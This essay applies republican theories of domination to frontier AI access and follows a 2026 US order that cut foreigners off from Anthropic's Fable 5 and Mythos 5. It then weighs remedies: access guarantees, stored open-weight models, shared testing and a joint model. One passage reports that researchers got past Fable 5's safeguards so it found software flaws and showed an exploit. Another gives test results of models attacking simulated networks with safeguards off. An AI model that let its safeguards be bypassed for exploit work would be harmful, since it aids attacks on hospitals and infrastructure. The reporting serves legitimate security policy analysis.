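Bohman's demoi problem is peculiar to democracies. It arises when one self-governing people (*demos* in Greek, plural *demoi*) rules others. More democracy at home doesn't solve it. Britain gave the vote to many more of its own men in 1867 and 1884 while it governed India, but this gave Indians no more say in London. The stakes with AI are nowhere near as high, but an American president's order can likewise be democratic for Americans and imposed on everyone else.

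Domination requires a power to interfere that the weaker side can neither control nor easily escape. Inequality, dependence and interference can each exist without domination. Norway is richer than Portugal but has no power over it. Japan depends on foreign farmers for most of its wheat, but it can buy from several countries, so no single seller can dictate to it. A court that makes a government obey a treaty interferes with that government, but under rules the government accepted and can help to change.

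Refusing to sell someone a product usually isn't interference. Pettit allowed for exceptions in *Republicanism* (1997), such as a pharmacist who, without good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. A people that loses access to an AI model is in the customer's position if it badly needs the model, has no alternative, and is cut off without good reason.

The argument that unequal AI capability creates domination can then be set out in steps:

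1. A few states and companies control frontier AI.
2. Other peoples increasingly need it.
3. Those who control it can cut off access or attach conditions.
4. The peoples who would lose access have no control over that power.
5. So those peoples are dominated in whatever they need frontier AI for.

The conclusion applies only to particular areas of policy. A people might be dominated in how it defends its power grid but still be free in how it runs its schools.

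### Do a few states and companies control frontier AI?

The research group Epoch AI has used customs records to estimate where AI chips go. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China and 18% to everyone else. Per person, Americans have received more than 70 times as much compute as people outside the two countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

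Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two cyber security specialists at the University of Surrey, cite a higher figure in *Sovereign by necessity?*, with the United States and China controlling about 90% of the compute used for frontier AI. One likely reason for the difference is that a data centre in Ireland can belong to an American company. They also report that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

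Several American companies compete to sell AI, so a customer dropped by one can turn to another. This gives large countries some protection from a single company's decisions, but gives small countries less. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or content moderation. Competition among American companies also doesn't protect countries from the American government, which has authority over all of them. Countries could turn to Chinese companies instead, but those are under the authority of China's government.

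### How badly do other peoples need it?

Cyber defence provides the best evidence that democracies need access to capable AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British government tests in which, within eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. In 2022, before such tools were available, a ransomware attack led Costa Rica, a small democracy without an army, to declare a national emergency. If attackers can attempt such attacks for so little money, defenders will want models at least as good, to find the security flaws first.

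Most successful attacks still exploit unpatched software and default passwords, though, which a country can fix without frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from a pound spent on these fixes than from a pound spent on training a model. For everyday work such as translating forms, last year's model is probably good enough.

Countries can also fall back on open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever a foreign government orders. CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees this as an attraction for customers alarmed by the June order, because "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use".

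This fallback is not far behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May, and the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months in October. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could widen to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American labs are making it harder for others to train models on their outputs.

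A lag of a few months can matter a lot when attackers and defenders are fighting each other, though it hardly matters for translating forms. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing institutes compared Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, with leading closed models from the United States. They switched off the closed models' safeguards to see the most those models could do.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
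|---|---|---|
| Took full control through 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network attack, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

A country that relied on Kimi K3 to check its hospitals' software would miss security flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. It would also need AI chips to run the model. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64, which a small country might have to rent from an American cloud company.

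The supply of new open-weight models isn't guaranteed either. Reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese models prompted objections from technology companies, and China could decide to stop releasing its new models abroad. Neither government could delete the copies that other countries already hold, so a country that has stored the weights would lose only later improvements.

For now, a people that lost access to the most advanced closed models would fall some months behind, and the loss would matter in a few fields, mainly security. They need those models less than the customer needs medicine, but their need could grow quickly. Segal thinks that if advanced models can be used to build better ones, the middle powers may never catch up, and the lag in months would then be a poor measure of how much they were missing.

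### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that used it to find flaws in their own software.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

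The order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before anyone foreign could use the models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this unprecedented. The department had long controlled chip exports, and in 2025 it wrote a rule on model weights, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. But since 2009 the department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export.

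Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government has not published the letter, as Tech Policy Press points out, and people still dispute what prompted it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including an open-weight Chinese one, and reported that they could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the report could check it.

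Allied governments reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, who said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis warned of "digital colonization". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the order a further step towards normalising such cut-offs.

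Shortly before the G7 leaders met at Évian, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels told Fortune (2026) that the other six were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and said he had forcefully urged the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, officials and Lutnick discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access. According to Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, these partners could be countries or companies.

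On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it had disappeared. Access to Mythos for organisations abroad took longer to return. Organisations in more than 15 countries had been using it before the order, but on 30 June Anthropic had restored it only to some American ones and was still discussing the rest with the government.

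Anthropic also accepted terms. It added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. It promised US officials earlier access to its most powerful future models, staff to work beside government testers, and compute for government research. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. If the filter blocks a harmless request from a programmer in Lyon, that programmer is subject to a rule that a company and a foreign government agreed on between themselves.

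### Access came back

One can fairly object that not much happened. Fable 5 had been out for three days when it became unavailable, its predecessor was still available, and most people had it back within three weeks. Some businesses had to stop work mid-task, but nobody has shown that the order did lasting damage outside the United States.

This is a good answer to the claim that the order caused a disaster, but it doesn't address the claim about domination, which concerns a government's power to cut people off, not how often it uses that power. The United States gave up none of that power in July, and by September it had found another use for it.

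Britain's AI Security Institute tests many leading models before their release, with the companies' agreement. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The news came out while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

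The US changed its position within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal, and he also credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few countries could arrange such a summit. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Narayan was asked whether the agreement would last, he said anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

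Britain got what it wanted because the American government was willing to listen, and Bohman objects to that kind of dependence on good will. The British case is a better example of domination than the June order, when Americans lost access along with everyone else, because in September a foreign government decided what British officials could find out about products sold to the British public.

### Do those who are cut off have any control?

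Americans had several ways to influence the June order. They can vote out the president, Congress can rewrite the export laws, and courts can strike down an order. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to cancel the order.

Foreigners had almost none of this. They can usually comment on a draft American regulation, since the law invites comments from anyone interested, but the 2018 export-control act exempts decisions made under it from that procedure. Foreigners therefore do badly on the five tests, because nobody outside the United States had a right to raise the matter and nobody owed them an answer. Anthropic said that blocking unsafe models should be part of a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Such a law would be an improvement, but unless it also let foreigners file, it would make the power more accountable to Americans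 and leave the demoi problem unchanged.

Other countries do have things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China dominates the supply of raw materials such as lithium. Foreign customers also provide a growing share of the AI companies' revenue, and they can leave. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries that fear another cut-off may turn to Chinese AI instead.

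If each side can hurt the other, each has some control over what the other does. Pettit called this reciprocal power and accepted that it can reduce domination. But he preferred a law that protects both sides, because people who are safe only through mutual threats have to keep threatening. The European Union, Japan and South Korea probably have some reciprocal power, which may help explain why the June order lasted less than three weeks.

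The Netherlands and Taiwan would find it hard to use their role in the chip supply chain as leverage. ASML's chipmaking machines contain American parts, and Washington has pressed the Dutch government for years over which customers may buy them. Taiwan depends on American arms. Withholding the machines would take months to hurt anyone, while a company can switch off a model in an evening. Most peoples have nothing comparable to withhold. Bolivia has some of the world's largest lithium deposits but mines very little of it, and Kenya's data workers are easy to replace with workers elsewhere.

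The best defence of the order is security. Pettit's pharmacist interferes by refusing only if he has no good reason to refuse, and a government that believes a model can break into power stations has a good reason to restrict it. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cyber security researcher, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believed it. Canadians would also be safer if nobody could use Fable 5 to attack a hospital.

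Security can justify some export controls without justifying this one. One of the legal grounds Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used an older model to find the same flaws. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

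Even when a control is well aimed, someone has to judge the reason for it. To be free from domination, a Canadian needs the American government to owe her country a reason and someone outside that government to be able to find it inadequate, but she doesn't need a veto over American security policy. Governments already accept this kind of outside review in trade, where a state that restricts imports on health grounds may have to defend its evidence before an international panel. They are much more reluctant to accept it for security, and the United States has rejected panel rulings on its security tariffs.

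On this evidence, the United States has dominating power over other democracies' use of the newest models. The scope of that power is small today, because the need for these models is still limited and open-weight models are close behind. Larger economies can also push back, so the argument is strongest for democracies such as Kenya and Bolivia, which nobody consulted about trusted partners and which would have the most trouble paying for a substitute. The argument doesn't show that any of these peoples has lost control of its politics in general.

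### Does the gap make it harder to start a deliberation?

The democratic minimum, the power of citizens to start deliberation, requires no compute. Kenyan nurses can ask for a discussion about diagnostic models even if Kenya never trains one. But people who raise an issue also have to persuade others that it is worth discussing, and the gap in AI capability matters for that.

Kenyan campaigners might want the UN Dialogue to discuss whether a new model makes attacks on mobile payments easier. The companies that built the model know the most about what it can do, and the American government increasingly sees new models first. The campaigners would have to rely on the companies' published results or on a testing institute with access. A single American request kept Mythos 5.1 from even Britain's institute, the best-funded in the world. Members of Parliament learned of this when the institute's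 director wrote to a committee.

Access is a bigger obstacle than money. A small team could run the British network test a hundred times for £6,500. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national programme for testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which a middle-income country could afford, especially with partners. But a country can't test a model it isn't allowed to use, and without skilled staff it may not know what to test for.

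The nurses are in a better position than the campaigners because they use their diagnostic model every day. If it misreads notes in Swahili, they can collect two hundred examples without a laboratory's help. The affected public often has better evidence than the company about harms that people see in ordinary use. It is at the greatest disadvantage on dangers that show up only in specialised tests, which include the catastrophic ones.

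A people also needs enough leverage to make others listen, and countries at the Évian summit had very unequal amounts of it. Leaders who depended on American models could press Lutnick over dinner because their countries mattered to Washington for other reasons. Kenya attended as a guest and joined some of the discussions, but most countries weren't there.

A government might also keep quiet for fear of losing the AI access it has. Pettit has long argued that people under someone's power learn to flatter and to censor themselves. Many of the leaders who complained in June avoided naming the United States, and Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, though ordinary diplomatic politeness would explain this just as well. The worry is more serious for a poor country that gets its models or chips on conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as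 part of its AI partnership with the United States, and a government bound by such conditions would hesitate to sponsor a petition that annoyed Washington.

Affected people should be able to raise a matter without depending on their governments, because one government is easier to buy off than many individuals who each hold that right. Weak states can also start deliberation. Costa Rica, which could not protect its own ministries from ransomware, circulated the model treaty against nuclear weapons. The most powerful states ignored that proposal, though, and they could ignore a small country's proposal on frontier AI too.

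### Guaranteeing access

The remedies differ enormously in price, and the dearest would not remove dependence altogether.

| Remedy | Rough cost | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee of access to foreign models | Whatever conditions the supplier attaches | The supplier could break its word |
| Stored open-weight models, with data centres to run them | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A lag of some months, longer on cyber tasks |
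| National or shared testing of models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Testers would still need access |
| A joint frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Foreign chips |

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate assurances like those governments use for energy and defence supplies. The supplier would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult before acting, exempt allies, and offer a remedy if it broke the terms. If such an agreement had existed in June, Lutnick would have had to show Canada which criterion Fable 5 met before the company switched it off.

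How much this agreement reduces domination depends on who settles disputes. If the American government judges whether it has kept its own promise, Canada is little better off than it is now. An outside arbitrator would give Canada some control, but Trump is unlikely to accept one. A government could also withdraw from the agreement. A long notice period would help, because a people with a year's warning can find another supplier.

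If only trusted partners were guaranteed secure access, the six other members of the G7 could have it while Bangladesh stayed exposed, with fewer powerful countries left to complain on its behalf. So the governments that can negotiate should ask for terms open to any state that meets published conditions.

### Pooling what countries have

Pettit thought weaker states could protect themselves from stronger ones by acting together. One precedent is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Its members must keep oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and share the burden in an emergency.

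Countries could similarly stockpile open-weight models. They would download each good one, store it in several places, and keep enough chips to run it for hospitals, banks and power companies if a foreign service stopped working. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend holding the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a cloud service. They also advise organisations to have at least two suppliers and to practise switching between them. A stored model isn't used up like oil, but it goes out of date.

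A shared testing institute would be the cheapest way to strengthen a people's position in deliberation. If ten countries split a $30 million annual budget, each would pay $3 million. The institute could test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and ten governments asking for access to a closed model would be harder to ignore than Kenya alone. It could also take requests from the public, so the campaigners could ask it to examine the model that worried them.

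Stored models and shared testing won't give anyone the newest capabilities, but that is an acceptable loss for most democracies. Together they would reduce the number of areas where a cut-off could do harm, and even fairly poor countries could afford them by sharing the cost.

### A joint frontier model

The most ambitious remedy is for democracies outside the United States to build a frontier model together. One estimate puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia could afford to share that. It would take a little over a third of 1% of their combined economic output each year, or about $165 for each of their roughly 760 million people.

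The money is much less certain to buy a place at the frontier. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than twice the joint project's yearly budget. The EU already hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, part of it for four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Five such centres would have fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with some 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

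The project would also have to buy its chips from American designers, who have them made in Taiwan. The United States has restricted chip exports before and could do so again, perhaps just as the joint model began to compete with American companies. Members would then depend on foreign chips instead of foreign models. That would still be an improvement, because chips already delivered keep working after an export ban, while a model on somebody else's servers may not.

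Europe once depended on the United States in a similar way for satellite navigation. Washington deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europeans built Galileo, an alternative that the United States could not switch off, but it took most of two decades and began its first services only in December 2016. A navigation signal from 2000 is still useful today, but an AI model that arrived sixteen years late would be worthless, and even a two-year delay might be too long.

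Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states shouldn't try to train frontier models, and they are clearly right about any single country. A coalition might have reason to build a model slightly behind the frontier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the leaders at Évian that democracies should also produce the world's "second most capable AI". His company would benefit from that policy, but a model that was six months behind the best and controlled by the coalition's members would protect them far better than a promise. Recruiting researchers may also be easier now, since the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

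A joint model could create new domination as well as reduce the existing kind. If Germany and Japan paid most of the costs, they might decide who could use the model, and the smaller members would then be under the power of two countries instead of one. Countries outside the coalition would gain another supplier, which would weaken the existing suppliers' power over them, but they would have no say in its terms either.

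The founders could deal with part of this in the charter by publishing the criteria for restricting access and letting affected people in any country file a complaint or propose a change. They would have to do it early. Parliaments would need to approve the $125 billion every year, which would give legislators leverage they rarely have, like Barney Frank's over the World Bank in 1993. Parliaments could refuse the first payment until the procedure was in place.
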